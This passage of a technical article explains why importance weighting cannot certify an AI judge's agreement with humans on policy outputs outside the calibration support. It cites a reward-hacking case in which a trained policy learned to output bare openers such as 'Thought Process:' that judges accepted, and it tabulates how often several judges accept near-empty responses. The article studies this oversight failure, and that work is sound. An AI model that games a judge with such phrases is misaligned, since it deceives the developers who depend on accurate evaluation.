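# Why importance weighting cannot restore an AI judge's guarantee for outputs outside its calibration support

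## The judge's guarantee and the reweighting meant to preserve it

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares other models' outputs in place of a human. Developers use judges because human evaluation is slow and expensive, and few developers could pay people to compare a million pairs of chatbot answers. But judges make mistakes, some of them systematic. A judge may favor the longer answer or whichever comes first in its prompt, and it may report high confidence in verdicts that most people would reject.

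Researchers have therefore tried to give judges a statistical guarantee. People label a sample of outputs, the calibration set, and the developer uses those labels to decide when to trust the judge. This gives a bound on how often the judge's verdicts differ from human ones. The bound applies to outputs from the same source as the calibration set, but developers usually train the judged model (the "policy") further, often toward higher scores from the judge itself, and its outputs change. Collecting new human labels after every change would defeat the purpose of having a judge. The standard fix, importance weighting, keeps the old labels and gives each one more or less weight depending on how much more or less likely the policy has become to produce that output.

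### Selective evaluation

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, proposed letting the judge abstain. The judge gives a verdict on an output only if its confidence reaches a threshold λ, and otherwise the output goes to a stronger judge or stays undecided. The guarantee concerns the verdicts that remain:

P(judge's verdict = human verdict, given confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

Here α is the tolerance, the largest rate of disagreement with humans that the developer will accept. When several people labeled the same output, the human verdict is the majority view. Since λ depends on a random sample of labels, an unlucky sample can produce a bad threshold. The inequality therefore holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, where the developer also chooses δ.

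To find λ, the method takes a candidate threshold and counts the disagreements among the calibration outputs that pass it. It accepts the threshold only if a count that low would have a probability of at most δ when the true disagreement rate is α. Suppose α and δ are both 10%, and the judge disagrees with the humans on 5 of 100 passing outputs. If the true disagreement rate were 10%, 5 or fewer disagreements would occur only about 6% of the time, so the method accepts the threshold. With 6 disagreements, the probability would be about 12%, and the method would reject the threshold even though the observed rate of 6% is well under the tolerance. The method begins with the strictest threshold, loosens it step by step, and keeps the last one before the test fails. Because the order is fixed in advance, it can try many thresholds without dividing δ among them.

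Jung and colleagues tested this on a dataset of summaries with 500 calibration labels, a tolerance of 10% and δ = 10%, over 1,000 random splits of the data. The accepted verdicts met the target in 90.8% of the splits, close to the 90% implied by δ. The judge gave a verdict on 55.7% of outputs (the answer rate). When they instead chose GPT-4's threshold from the observed rate alone, the verdicts met the target in 47.5% of the splits.

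*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies a recent form of the guarantee to factual questions. If the judge is unsure of a verdict, it searches the web and tries again under a second threshold. If it is still unsure, it abstains and flags the case for human review. Average error among accepted verdicts stayed at or below the tolerance in all 32 combinations of answering model, judge and dataset. The labels came from comparison with reference answers, so "agreement with humans" here means agreement with an answer key. The guarantee sets no minimum for the share of answers that receive a verdict, which could even be zero. That share varied far more than the error rate. At a tolerance of 20%, one small judge gave verdicts on 7% of the answers in a hard dataset without search and on 82% with it.

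*SCOPE* (2026), by Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, gives a weaker guarantee without δ, in which the bound holds on average over calibration sets. Each accepted agreement adds α to a total, each accepted disagreement subtracts 1 − α, and a threshold passes if the total reaches 1. At a tolerance of 10%, ten agreements in a row are enough, while the binomial test above would need 22. However, the error rate may exceed the tolerance for any particular calibration set, with no stated limit on how often that happens.

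### Sets of verdicts

The second kind of guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a framework that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s. The judge returns a set of possible verdicts, and the probability that this set contains the human verdict, called the coverage, is guaranteed to be at least 1 − α.

The construction needs a score s(x, y) that is high when verdict y looks implausible for output x, such as one minus the probability that the judge assigns to y. The developer computes the score of the human verdict on each of the n calibration outputs and sorts the scores. With 99 labels and a tolerance of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new output, the set contains every verdict whose score is at or below the threshold. If the new output comes from the same distribution as the other 99, the score of its human verdict is equally likely to hold any rank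 from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

For a question with two possible verdicts, a set with one member is a decision. A set with both members always contains the human verdict but decides nothing, so Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *CS-WCP*, treat it as abstention. With more than two possible verdicts, a set can rule out some without settling on one. The method in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) narrows several candidate responses to a shortlist, then picks one if a second test certifies the choice, and otherwise abstains or escalates. Large sets can also indicate that a judge is unreliable. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), the coverage guarantee held for all 16 pairings of judge and grading criterion, but the sets for fluency and consistency contained nearly every possible grade because the judges could not grade those qualities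 reliably.

Coverage and selective agreement are different guarantees that are easy to confuse. In one of Shihab and Afrin's experiments with two possible verdicts, their method reached 97.3% coverage on average and returned a single verdict on 25.6% of outputs. A set containing both verdicts always includes the correct one, so all the misses, 2.7% of outputs, were among the single verdicts. Roughly one single verdict in ten was therefore wrong.

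### When the policy's outputs change

Both guarantees require the calibration and deployment outputs to come from the same distribution. In the selective case, the test assumes that the judge's errors on accepted calibration outputs are independent and have the same probability as its errors on accepted deployment outputs. In the conformal case, the argument about ranks requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration outputs and the new one together leaves their joint probability unchanged. If the policy moves toward outputs on which the judge errs more often, the calibration labels understate the judge's error rate in deployment, and the threshold is too lenient.

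How much this matters depends on the shift. Jung and colleagues calibrated on conversations from one group of chat models and tested on another group with no model in common. At a target of 85% agreement, 91.0% of the splits still succeeded, and the answer rate was 55.4%, compared with 63.2% in their main experiment. This is reassuring about a change from one ordinary chat model to another, but it is weaker evidence about a policy that training has pushed toward high judge scores. Larger shifts do cause coverage to fall short. When Shihab and Afrin calibrated judges on one task and deployed them on another, unweighted conformal sets with a 90% target covered the human or reference verdict 88.2% of the time on average, and missed the target in 128 of 336 transfers. During training, the shift recurs with every update, so *Range-GRPO* (2026), which builds conformal intervals around judge scores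 while the policy is still learning, reweights the calibration data.

P is the distribution of the calibration outputs, and Q is the distribution of the policy's outputs after optimization. An output x includes its prompt, and both answers if the judge compares a pair. Importance weighting applies only to covariate shift, where the distribution of outputs changes from P to Q but the probability h(y | x) that a human gives verdict y on output x stays the same.

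The likelihood ratio, or weight, is w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p and q are the probabilities (or densities) of x under P and Q. An output with w(x) = 3 has become three times as likely. Now take any quantity f(x) whose average under Q is of interest, such as the chance that the judge disagrees with a human on x. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) gives

E_Q[f] = Σ q(x) f(x) = Σ p(x) · (q(x)/p(x)) · f(x) = E_P[w · f].

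The left side is an average over the unlabeled deployment outputs, and the right side is a weighted average over the labeled calibration outputs. Setting f to 1 everywhere shows that the weights average to 1 under P.

The covariate shift assumption matters when f also depends on the human verdict. The joint probability of an output and its verdict is p(x)h(y | x) in calibration and q(x)h(y | x) in deployment, so h cancels in their ratio and leaves w(x). The weight therefore depends only on the output, and defining it requires no new human labels. For conformal prediction, Wang and Goel (2026) explain in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* that if f records whether a score is at most t, the identity recovers the whole distribution of deployment scores from calibration scores, which is enough to set a threshold.

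### The weighted procedure

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, turned this into a method with an exact guarantee for finite samples. The version that keeps the judge and its score fixed works as follows.

1. For each calibration output x_i with human verdict y_i, compute the score S_i = s(x_i, y_i).
2. Compute the weight w(x_i) of each calibration output, and also the weight w(x) of the new output x that awaits a verdict.
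3. Divide each weight by the total, w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x), so that the n + 1 shares add up to 1.
4. Place each calibration output's share at its score S_i, and place the new output's share at infinity.
5. Take as the threshold the smallest t for which the shares at scores up to t add up to at least 1 − α.
6. Return every verdict y with s(x, y) at or below the threshold.

If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary conformal method. Step 4 sets the new output's score to infinity, the worst possible value, because the human verdict needed to compute it is unknown. The larger the new output's share of the total weight, the higher the threshold. If that share is large enough, the set contains every verdict. Two outputs from the same policy can therefore have different thresholds.

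*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) explains in full why these weights are correct. Suppose all n + 1 outputs and their human verdicts are shuffled together, and we want the probability that item i is the one from deployment. If it is, then item i came from Q and the others came from P, so the probability of the pile is q for item i times p for each of the others. That equals w(x_i) times the product of p over the entire pile. The product is the same for every i, so the probability that item i is the deployment output is its share of the total weight. The deployment output's score therefore behaves like a draw from the weighted collection of scores, and it is at or below the weighted threshold with probability at least 1 − α. Since only the shares matter, w needs to be known only up to a constant factor.

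Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 NASA measurements of airfoil noise, a problem unrelated to AI judges. They created a controlled shift by resampling the test data with known weights, and ran 5,000 trials with a 90% coverage target. On average, ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2% of the test points without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighted intervals covered 90.8% under the shift, though their coverage varied more from trial to trial than that of ordinary intervals without the shift.

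The same correction applies to selective evaluation. Let a be 1 when the judge accepts an output and 0 when it abstains, and let d be 1 when its verdict disagrees with the human one. The disagreement rate among accepted verdicts under Q is E_P[w·a·d] / E_P[w·a], and we can estimate both expectations from the calibration labels. Certifying the rate is harder than estimating it, because a weighted count of disagreements no longer follows the binomial distribution that the original test relies on. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reviews several methods for controlling this ratio under covariate shift, and studies what must be given up to guarantee a minimum answer rate as well.

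Everything above depends on three assumptions. One of them is that Q has no mass where P has none. Otherwise, w involves a division by zero, and some deployment outputs have no counterpart among the labeled outputs. Optimization is more likely to violate this assumption than the other two.

Second, the developer must know w. The theorem uses the true ratio, so a guarantee based on an estimated ratio is only as good as the estimate. Liu and colleagues proved that if the developer knows only an upper limit on the ratio, no fixed amount of data is enough in every case to certify both a disagreement rate and a minimum answer rate.

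The third assumption is covariate shift itself, which means that human verdicts on a given output stay the same. A change of annotators or their instructions could break it even if the policy doesn't change. Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable. Shihab and Afrin showed that a method for binary verdicts that guarantees coverage however the verdicts might change must return sets with an average size of at least 2(1 − α). At a 90% target, that is 1.8 of the 2 possible verdicts, so the method would abstain most of the time. Checking the assumption requires some new labels, and even those may not show what caused a discrepancy. Shihab and Afrin compared average verdicts within groups of similar items before and after each change of task, and found a detectable difference in 71 of the 336 transfers. Either the verdicts on given items had changed or the items within a group had, and the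 comparison cannot distinguish the two.

### A case that works

Suppose a policy produces two kinds of output, short answers and long explanations, and the judge is less accurate on the long ones. The share of short outputs falls from 80% before optimization to 40% afterwards. The tolerance is 10%, and the judge accepts every output at the current threshold.

| | Short answers | Long explanations | All outputs |
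|---|---|---|---|
| Share in calibration (P) | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Share in deployment (Q) | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Weight w | 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 | 0.6/0.2 = 3 | average 1 under P |
| Disagreement with humans | 5% | 20% | 8% under P, 14% under Q |

The calibration rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%, within the tolerance. The deployment rate is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%, well outside it. The rate rises because deployment has a larger share of the outputs that the judge handles badly, even though the judge is no worse at either kind of output.

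A set of 1,000 calibration labels that matches these rates exactly has 800 short answers with 40 disagreements and 200 long explanations with 40 disagreements. The unweighted disagreement rate is 80 out of 1,000, or 8%. With the weights, the disagreements add up to 0.5 × 40 + 3 × 40 = 140, and the outputs to 0.5 × 800 + 3 × 200 = 1,000. The weighted rate is 14%, which equals the true deployment rate even though the calculation uses no labels from deployment.

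The developer now knows that the threshold is too lenient and can look for a better one. Suppose a stricter threshold accepts 600 of the short answers and 100 of the long explanations, with 12 disagreements in each group. The weighted disagreements total 6 + 36 = 42 and the weighted accepted outputs total 300 + 300 = 600, a rate of 7%. A direct count for deployment gives the same rate. Of 1,000 new outputs, 400 are short, and the judge accepts 300 of them with 6 disagreements. The other 600 are long, and it accepts 300 of them with 36 disagreements. The estimate is under the tolerance again, though a certificate would also need a margin for sampling error. The answer rate has dropped from 100% to 60%.

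The same arithmetic applies to conformal sets. If "disagreement" in the table means that the human verdict falls outside the set, coverage is 92% in calibration and 86% in deployment, and the weighted procedure raises the threshold until coverage is back at 90%. The new output's own weight has little effect here, because a long explanation adds 3 to a total of 1,000, which puts only about 0.3% of the weight at infinity.

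Shihab and Afrin ran experiments very close to this example. They mixed outputs from three sources in proportions such as 60/20/20 for calibration and 20/60/20 for deployment, so the largest weight was 3, and again aimed for 90% coverage. Without weights, coverage fell short in 44 of 336 transfers. With the true weights it fell short in 27, and with weights estimated by counting unlabeled outputs from each source, it fell short in 28. The improvement was modest, partly because the unweighted sets already covered 95.4% on average, above the 90% target. Even exact weights would leave some shortfalls, because the theorem bounds average coverage, and coverage with individual calibration sets varies around that average. The estimated weights did almost as well as the true ones, as expected with only three sources to count and labeled examples from each.

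## Outputs that the calibration data cannot speak about

Weighting worked in that example because the calibration set contained 200 long explanations. If it had contained none, there would have been no examples to apply the weight of 3 to. The estimate would have been 5%, based on the short answers alone, while the true deployment rate was 14%.

### Three kinds of gap

For text, which is discrete, the support of a distribution P is the set of outputs x with p(x) > 0. Continuous features, such as the coordinates of a text embedding, need a different definition because any single point may have probability zero. For these, *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) includes a point in the support if every open region around it has positive probability. The off-support mass s is the share of the policy's outputs that lie where P has no probability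 or density.

An output may be missing from the calibration set because P gives it zero probability. No calibration set drawn from P, however large, will contain it.

P may instead give the output a tiny positive probability. The weight is then finite, though possibly enormous, and the importance-weighting identity still holds on average over all possible calibration sets.

Finally, the n labeled outputs may include none of a certain kind even though P produces that kind at a modest rate. If a kind of output has a probability of 0.1% under P, a sample of 500 labeled outputs will miss it with probability 0.999^500, or about 61%. Seeing none among 500 shows, at 95% confidence, only that its probability is below about 0.6%.

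A developer with 500 labels cannot tell from them whether a gap comes from bad luck, tiny probability under P, or zero probability under P. More labels from P would eventually fill the first kind of gap, would fill the second very slowly, and would never fill the third.

### What the weights recover

When P gives some of the policy's outputs zero probability, the importance-weighting identity shrinks to

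E_P[w · f] = Σ q(x) f(x), with the sum over outputs where p(x) > 0.

The right side omits the policy's off-support outputs, so it is no longer the full average under Q. Setting f to 1 shows that the weights average 1 − s instead of 1. If f is the chance that the judge disagrees with a human, the right side is (1 − s)r, where r is the disagreement rate among on-support outputs.

The weighted estimate for selective evaluation divides by the total weight, which hides the gap in support. The result, (1 − s)r/(1 − s) = r, is correct only for the on-support outputs. A developer with exact weights might notice that they average 0.8 instead of 1. But conformal prediction needs the weights only up to a constant factor, which leaves no meaningful average to check, and some estimation methods, including one of the baselines Shihab and Afrin tested, force the average to 1.

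A low average doesn't prove that s is positive either. Suppose a kind of output has probability 0.1% under P and 20% under Q, so its weight is 200. In the 61% of calibration sets that miss it, the weights average about 0.8, just as they would if s were 0.2. If a set contains exactly one such output, the average is about 1.2.

### Two worlds with the same data

Could some cleverer method find the disagreement rate on the off-support outputs? Four premises rule it out:

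1. The calibration set contains no human verdict on any off-support output.
2. The policy's unlabeled outputs show what the policy now produces, and the developer can run the judge on them, but they come without human verdicts.
3. Covariate shift places no limit on the human verdict on an off-support output, because that output never occurs in calibration.
4. Nothing else that the developer assumes links human verdicts off support to human verdicts on support.

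Two worlds can have the same P, Q, judge and human verdicts on outputs inside the calibration support, while humans agree with the judge on every output outside it in one world and disagree on every one in the other. The labeled data, the unlabeled outputs and the judge's verdicts on those outputs have the same distribution in both worlds. Any method, even a randomized one, therefore gives each possible answer with the same probability in both worlds.

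The true disagreement rate is (1 − s)r in the first world and (1 − s)r + s in the second. If humans agree with the judge on only some of the off-support outputs, the rate can take any value between these two.

With s = 0.2 and r = 0.05, the on-support outputs contribute 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so the true rate is between 0.04 and 0.24. At a tolerance of 10%, the judge could meet the target comfortably or miss it by a factor of more than two, and the normalized estimate would be 5% in both cases. More labels from P would make the estimate of r more precise, but the interval would still be 0.2 wide.

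The same arithmetic applies to conformal sets. Suppose 20% of outputs are off support, coverage is 90% on support, and the set for each off-support output contains only one of the two possible verdicts. Overall coverage is then between 72% and 92%.

A small off-support mass s does no harm if the on-support rate r is far enough below the tolerance α. The upper end of the interval stays within the tolerance when s is at most (α − r)/(1 − r), which is about 5.3% for r = 5% and α = 10%. A developer who could show that s is within this limit would need no assumption about the missing outputs.

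Chen and Xia justify the third premise by pointing out that probability theory defines the chance of a verdict given an output only up to sets of probability zero. Where P has no mass, one can assign that chance any value without altering the distribution of the calibration data. The average change in labels over the target distribution then has no definite value, and no sample can estimate it. The premise may still seem odd, because people would surely have a verdict on an off-support output if asked, and a change in the policy gives them no reason to revise it. For judges, it seems right to treat that verdict as a real fact whatever P produces, but the calibration labels contain no information about it.

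### Related impossibility results

Shihab and Afrin's proof that sets must contain at least 1.8 of the 2 verdicts on average at a 90% target also uses a two-worlds argument. In one world every human verdict in deployment is 0, and in the other every verdict is 1. The method receives the same data in both, so its sets must contain 0 at least 90% of the time and 1 at least 90% of the time. The average set size is therefore at least 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8.

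Their result allows human verdicts to change on every output, whereas covariate shift leaves only the off-support verdicts unconstrained. The same addition still works in this narrower case. If on-support coverage is c, the sets for off-support outputs must have an average size of at least 2(1 − α − (1 − s)c)/s. With s = 0.2 and on-support coverage of exactly 90%, this minimum is again 1.8. If on-support coverage were perfect, it would fall to 1.0, because all the misses the guarantee allows could then occur off support.

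Older results come from domain adaptation, which studies how to train a classifier with labeled examples from a source distribution and only unlabeled examples from a target distribution. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) collects several by Ben-David and co-authors. One theorem, from 2010, assumes covariate shift and that some classifier in the chosen class does well on both distributions. Even under these assumptions, there are pairs of distributions on which every algorithm can fail. Whatever the sample sizes, some assignment of target labels gives the algorithm's classifier an error of at least 50%, with probability at least 50%. In the theorem, the labeled source distribution is fixed before the target labels are chosen. Under covariate shift, the target labels can then vary only where the source has no mass, which is the two-worlds situation.

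The same conclusion holds in a companion theorem, which replaces the assumption of a shared classifier with the assumption that the two input distributions are close. Close means that they give similar probability to any region where two classifiers in the class disagree. Distributions can be close in this sense and have no outputs in common. In one example, the source points are the odd multiples of a small step ξ between 0 and 1, all labeled 0, and the target points are the even multiples, all labeled 1. Any interval contains almost the same share of each, so the distance is ξ. Covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both distributions, so none has conflicting labels. The best threshold classifier for the source makes no errors there but is wrong on at least 1 − ξ of the target.

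Ben-David and Urner showed in 2012 that learning the target labels can take many examples even when the source covers the whole target. In their setting, w never exceeds 2 and every target label is the same, so a single labeled target example would reveal them all. Without one, no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ unless the source and target samples together contain at least √((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X|) examples, where |X| is the number of possible inputs. For a trillion possible inputs and ε = δ = 10%, that is about 775,000 examples. So many are needed to find out which of the labeled source inputs also occur in the target. A developer who knew w exactly would escape this bound, since any source example with positive weight would reveal the target label.

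All three theorems concern training a classifier, whereas the judge already exists and the developer only wants to certify it. But the obstacle in the first two also applies to certification. When the target lies within the source's support, weighting can work very well. In another of the survey's examples, the source is spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and the target covers only a short stretch at its end. The classifier that does best on the source is wrong on the entire target, but after reweighting, the error approaches zero as the sample sizes grow.

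### A policy that stopped answering

In the second world, the judge was wrong on every off-support output. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a case close to this in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained a policy, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions. A larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged each response by comparing it with a reference answer and returning YES or NO. The policy earned a reward for each YES.

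During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. For 94.26% of the questions, its entire response was "Thought Process:", and for another 3% it was "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of these responses, although they answered nothing. The same judge had agreed closely with humans on 500 ordinary answers (Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so a calibration set made of such answers would not have revealed the problem.

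They then tested ten fixed responses on a range of judges. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and the other six were openers such as "Solution", three of them in other languages. None contains an answer, so every acceptance is an error. The table shows the results for six judges beside their accuracy on VerifyBench, a set of more ordinary responses with human-checked labels. The last column applies the earlier example to each judge, assuming that near-empty responses make up 20% of the policy's outputs and that the judge disagrees with humans on 5% of the rest.

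| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Near-empty responses accepted, average | Worst case | Overall disagreement in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master-RM-7B | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% | 5.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% | 17.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% | 20.1% |

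The accuracies differ by about 3 percentage points, but the overall disagreement rates are spread across most of the range from 4% to 24%. In one of the worst cases, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a blank space as the correct solution to 57.7% of the problems in MATH, a set of high-school mathematics problems. Zhao and colleagues trained a judge, Master-RM-7B, specifically to reject such responses.

Training pushed the policy toward these outputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that with yes-or-no rewards, the training objective depends only on the probability of acceptance, so it does not distinguish a correct response from a wrong one that the judge accepts. A two-word response that the judge accepts most of the time is also much easier to learn than mathematics.

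The general-purpose models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Evidence on newer judges is mixed and mostly concerns other kinds of response. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges on answers that came with explanations. Plausible explanations made all of them except Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna more likely to accept the answer. So some newer judges resist a related kind of persuasion, but that doesn't establish how they treat a blank response.

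*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports experiments in which the same collapse occurred in 5 of 10 training runs on MATH against a yes-or-no judge. The runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly onto empty outputs. Retraining the judge on the phrases that had fooled it prevented all eight collapses across two datasets, but a new search still found phrases that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

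### Does a language model ever give zero probability?

One might object that none of these outputs has zero probability. A language model gives every possible next token, and therefore every finite text, a positive probability. If the calibration outputs come from a language model, then s = 0 and all the weights are finite. Even "Thought Process:" followed by nothing must have had some probability before training, since the policy had to produce it to earn a reward for it.

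A raw language model gives every token some probability, but developers often sample from a truncated version. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p. Both give the remaining tokens a probability of exactly zero. Suppose a developer uses the same model in calibration and deployment but truncates only in calibration, and the removed tokens account for 1% of the probability at each step. A 200-token answer in deployment then has a 0.99^200, or 13%, chance of containing none of the removed tokens, so 87% of the deployment probability falls outside the calibration support.

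This example also shows that exact support can be too strict a standard. Most of those answers are ordinary apart from a few unusual words, and the judge probably handles them about as well as the rest. That belief is reasonable, but it comes from experience with judges, not from the weights.

Calibration outputs may also come from people or fixed procedures instead of a language model. For example, a fixed procedure made the summaries with swapped names in Shihab and Afrin's data. An output x includes its prompt, so if the calibration prompts come from a fixed list of questions, any output for a question outside the list has zero probability under the calibration distribution.

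Even with full support, the calibration set is finite, and training samples far more outputs than people label. If the policy initially produced a bare opener once in 20,000 responses, a set of 500 labeled responses would have only about a 2.5% chance of including one. The training run of Zhao and colleagues used four responses to each of 30,000 questions, or 120,000 in total. At a constant rate, about six of those would be bare openers, and the rate would rise as the judge rewarded them. Testing the judge beforehand has the same limit. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) notes that finding no false positives when an automatic checker is run on generated test cases doesn't mean there are none among all possible responses.

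The two-worlds argument still holds with a small correction. Suppose training raises bare openers from 1 in 20,000 to 20% of the policy's outputs, and the judge disagrees with humans on 5% of everything else. The two worlds differ only in whether humans agree with the judge on every opener or on none, so overall disagreement is 4% in the good world and 24% in the bad one. The developer's data can differ between the worlds only if the calibration set includes an opener, which happens 2.5% of the time. A valid method with δ = 10% can certify the judge at a tolerance of 10% with probability at most 10% in the bad world, and therefore at most 12.5% in the good world. Unless it assumes something about the openers, the method must fail to certify the judge on the full set of outputs at least 87.5% of the time in the good world, even with exact weights and a judge well within the tolerance.

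### Judges that generalize

The more serious objection is to the fourth premise. A judge is a general language model that learned from far more text than the calibration set, so there is no reason to expect it to fail exactly where P's support ends. For example, Jung and colleagues found that a threshold calibrated on some chat models still worked on others. Similarly, Master-RM-7B's training data included 20,000 opening sentences from solutions, all labeled as wrong, and the model rejected almost all of the ten test responses even though none of them was in that data.

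The guarantee can still hold if the judge generalizes, and the assumption this requires may be modest. If the judge disagrees with humans on at most a share ρ of the off-support outputs, the overall rate is at most (1 − s)r + sρ. With s = 0.2, r = 0.05 and a tolerance of 10%, the developer needs ρ to be at most 30%. Few people would doubt that assumption for answers with a few unusual words. For near-empty responses, it would have been true on average for four judges in the table and false for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B.

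Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, worked out when such generalization is guaranteed. They consider predictors that receive a representation of the input (a set of features computed from it), and they assume unlimited source data. To guarantee that every predictor optimal on the source is also optimal on the target, the representation must keep the information needed to predict the labels and have the same support in both distributions. If the supports differ, some predictor optimal on the source will do badly on the target. They also proved a "no free lunch" result for representations chosen without knowledge of the target. For every target outside the source's support on which such a representation beats a constant, uninformative one, there are many on which it does worse.

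These theorems suggest that it is more useful to define support by an answer's relevant features than by its exact string, since different strings can share them. If a set of features captured everything that affects whether the judge and humans disagree, P would only need to cover the features of the policy's outputs, and an odd word in a long answer would not put it outside the support. But whether the features capture everything depends on human verdicts on outputs that nobody has labeled. Length might seem irrelevant among calibration answers of 100 to 300 tokens but matter a great deal for a two-token answer.

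A more capable judge doesn't necessarily generalize better. Qwen2.5-72B is more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on VerifyBench (94.3% against 89.1%), but it accepted 66.8% of the near-empty responses, while the smaller model accepted 12.6%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution, ignoring the response. In support of this explanation, removing the question from the judge's prompt cut the 72B model's acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. On a set of open-ended questions, however, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote of five verdicts was no more dependable. It lowered the rate from 51.4% to 5.3% on a set of questions from many subjects but raised it from 87.6% to 95.5% on GSM8K.

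A bound on ρ must also hold for the outputs the policy produces after optimization, and success on ordinary chat models is weak evidence that it will. Gupta and Joshi point out that nearly all published error rates for automatic checkers come from fixed sets of outputs. They cite one checker, working without reference answers, that rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger model.

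## How large the likelihood ratio grows under optimization

In the last example, training raised bare openers from 1 in 20,000 responses to 1 in 5, giving them a weight of 4,000. Some optimization methods cannot produce weights that large, while others produce weights too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. We assume that the calibration outputs come from the policy before optimization and, for now, that the prompts stay the same.

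### Best-of-N

The simplest kind of optimization leaves the model alone. In best-of-N sampling, the developer draws N responses from the policy, scores them, often with the judge itself, and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that the score is continuous, so that ties never happen, and let F(x) be the output's score percentile, the share of the policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower. For x to win, one of the N draws must be x and the other N − 1 must all score lower. Any of the N draws could be the winner, so

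q(x) = N · p(x) · F(x)^(N−1), and therefore w(x) = N · F(x)^(N−1).

For best-of-N, the weight never exceeds N because F is at most 1, and the selected outputs have zero probability of falling outside the calibration support. The strong form of the thesis, that optimization moves outputs to where the calibration data has no density, is therefore false in this case.

The bound holds whether or not the score is continuous. Any rule that picks one of N draws can return x only if x is among them, which has probability at most N · p(x). If the policy produces a response once in 20,000 tries, N would have to be about 4,500 for that response to make up 20% of the selected outputs, even if it outscored every other response.

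The KL divergence, KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log w], is a common summary of the whole shift. It is the average log weight of the new outputs, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For best-of-N, researchers long used the formula log N − (N−1)/N. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound. The bound is nearly exact when no single response is likely to appear twice among the N draws, but it can be far too high when outputs repeat. If a policy has only two equally likely outputs, the better one can at most double in probability, so the divergence stays below log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is.

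| N | Largest weight | KL divergence (nats) | Top share of calibration outputs that supplies half of the new ones | Expected labels in that share, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.6 | 15.9% | 80 |
| 16 | 16 | 1.8 | 4.2% | 21 |
| 64 | 64 | 3.2 | 1.1% | 5 |
| 256 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.3% | 1 |

The calibration data thins gradually where the new outputs fall, and the developer can predict this from N alone. But the shift can still do harm when the weights are bounded. Suppose the judge disagrees with humans only on the highest-scoring 5% of calibration outputs. With N = 16, the highest-scoring output falls in that group with probability 1 − 0.95^16, so the disagreement rate rises from 5% to 56%. Reweighting works here because a set of 500 labels contains about 25 of these outputs, and the weights make them count for more.

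The bound weakens quickly if selection happens several times within one response. In blockwise decoding, the developer samples K continuations of, say, 16 tokens, keeps the best, and continues from there. Each block can multiply the weight by up to K. A 256-token response has 16 such blocks, so with K = 16 the weight can reach 16^16, or about 2 × 10^19. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports an upper limit of 27.7 nats for such a method with those settings.

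### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Training often maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy:

E_Q[r(x)] − β · KL(Q‖P).

The reward r may be the judge's score, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best Q, define a tilted distribution p*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β)/Z, where Z = E_P[exp(r/β)] makes the probabilities add up to 1. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, rewrite the objective as

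β · log Z − β · KL(Q‖p*).

The first term doesn't depend on Q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is p* itself. Dividing by p(x) gives

w(x) = exp(r(x)/β)/Z.

The weight grows exponentially with the reward, and halving β squares the factor exp(r/β). Suppose rewards under P are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Under the best policy, they are still normal with the same standard deviation, but their mean is 1/β.

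| β | New average reward | KL divergence (nats) | Weight at the new average | Expected labels above the new average, out of 500 |
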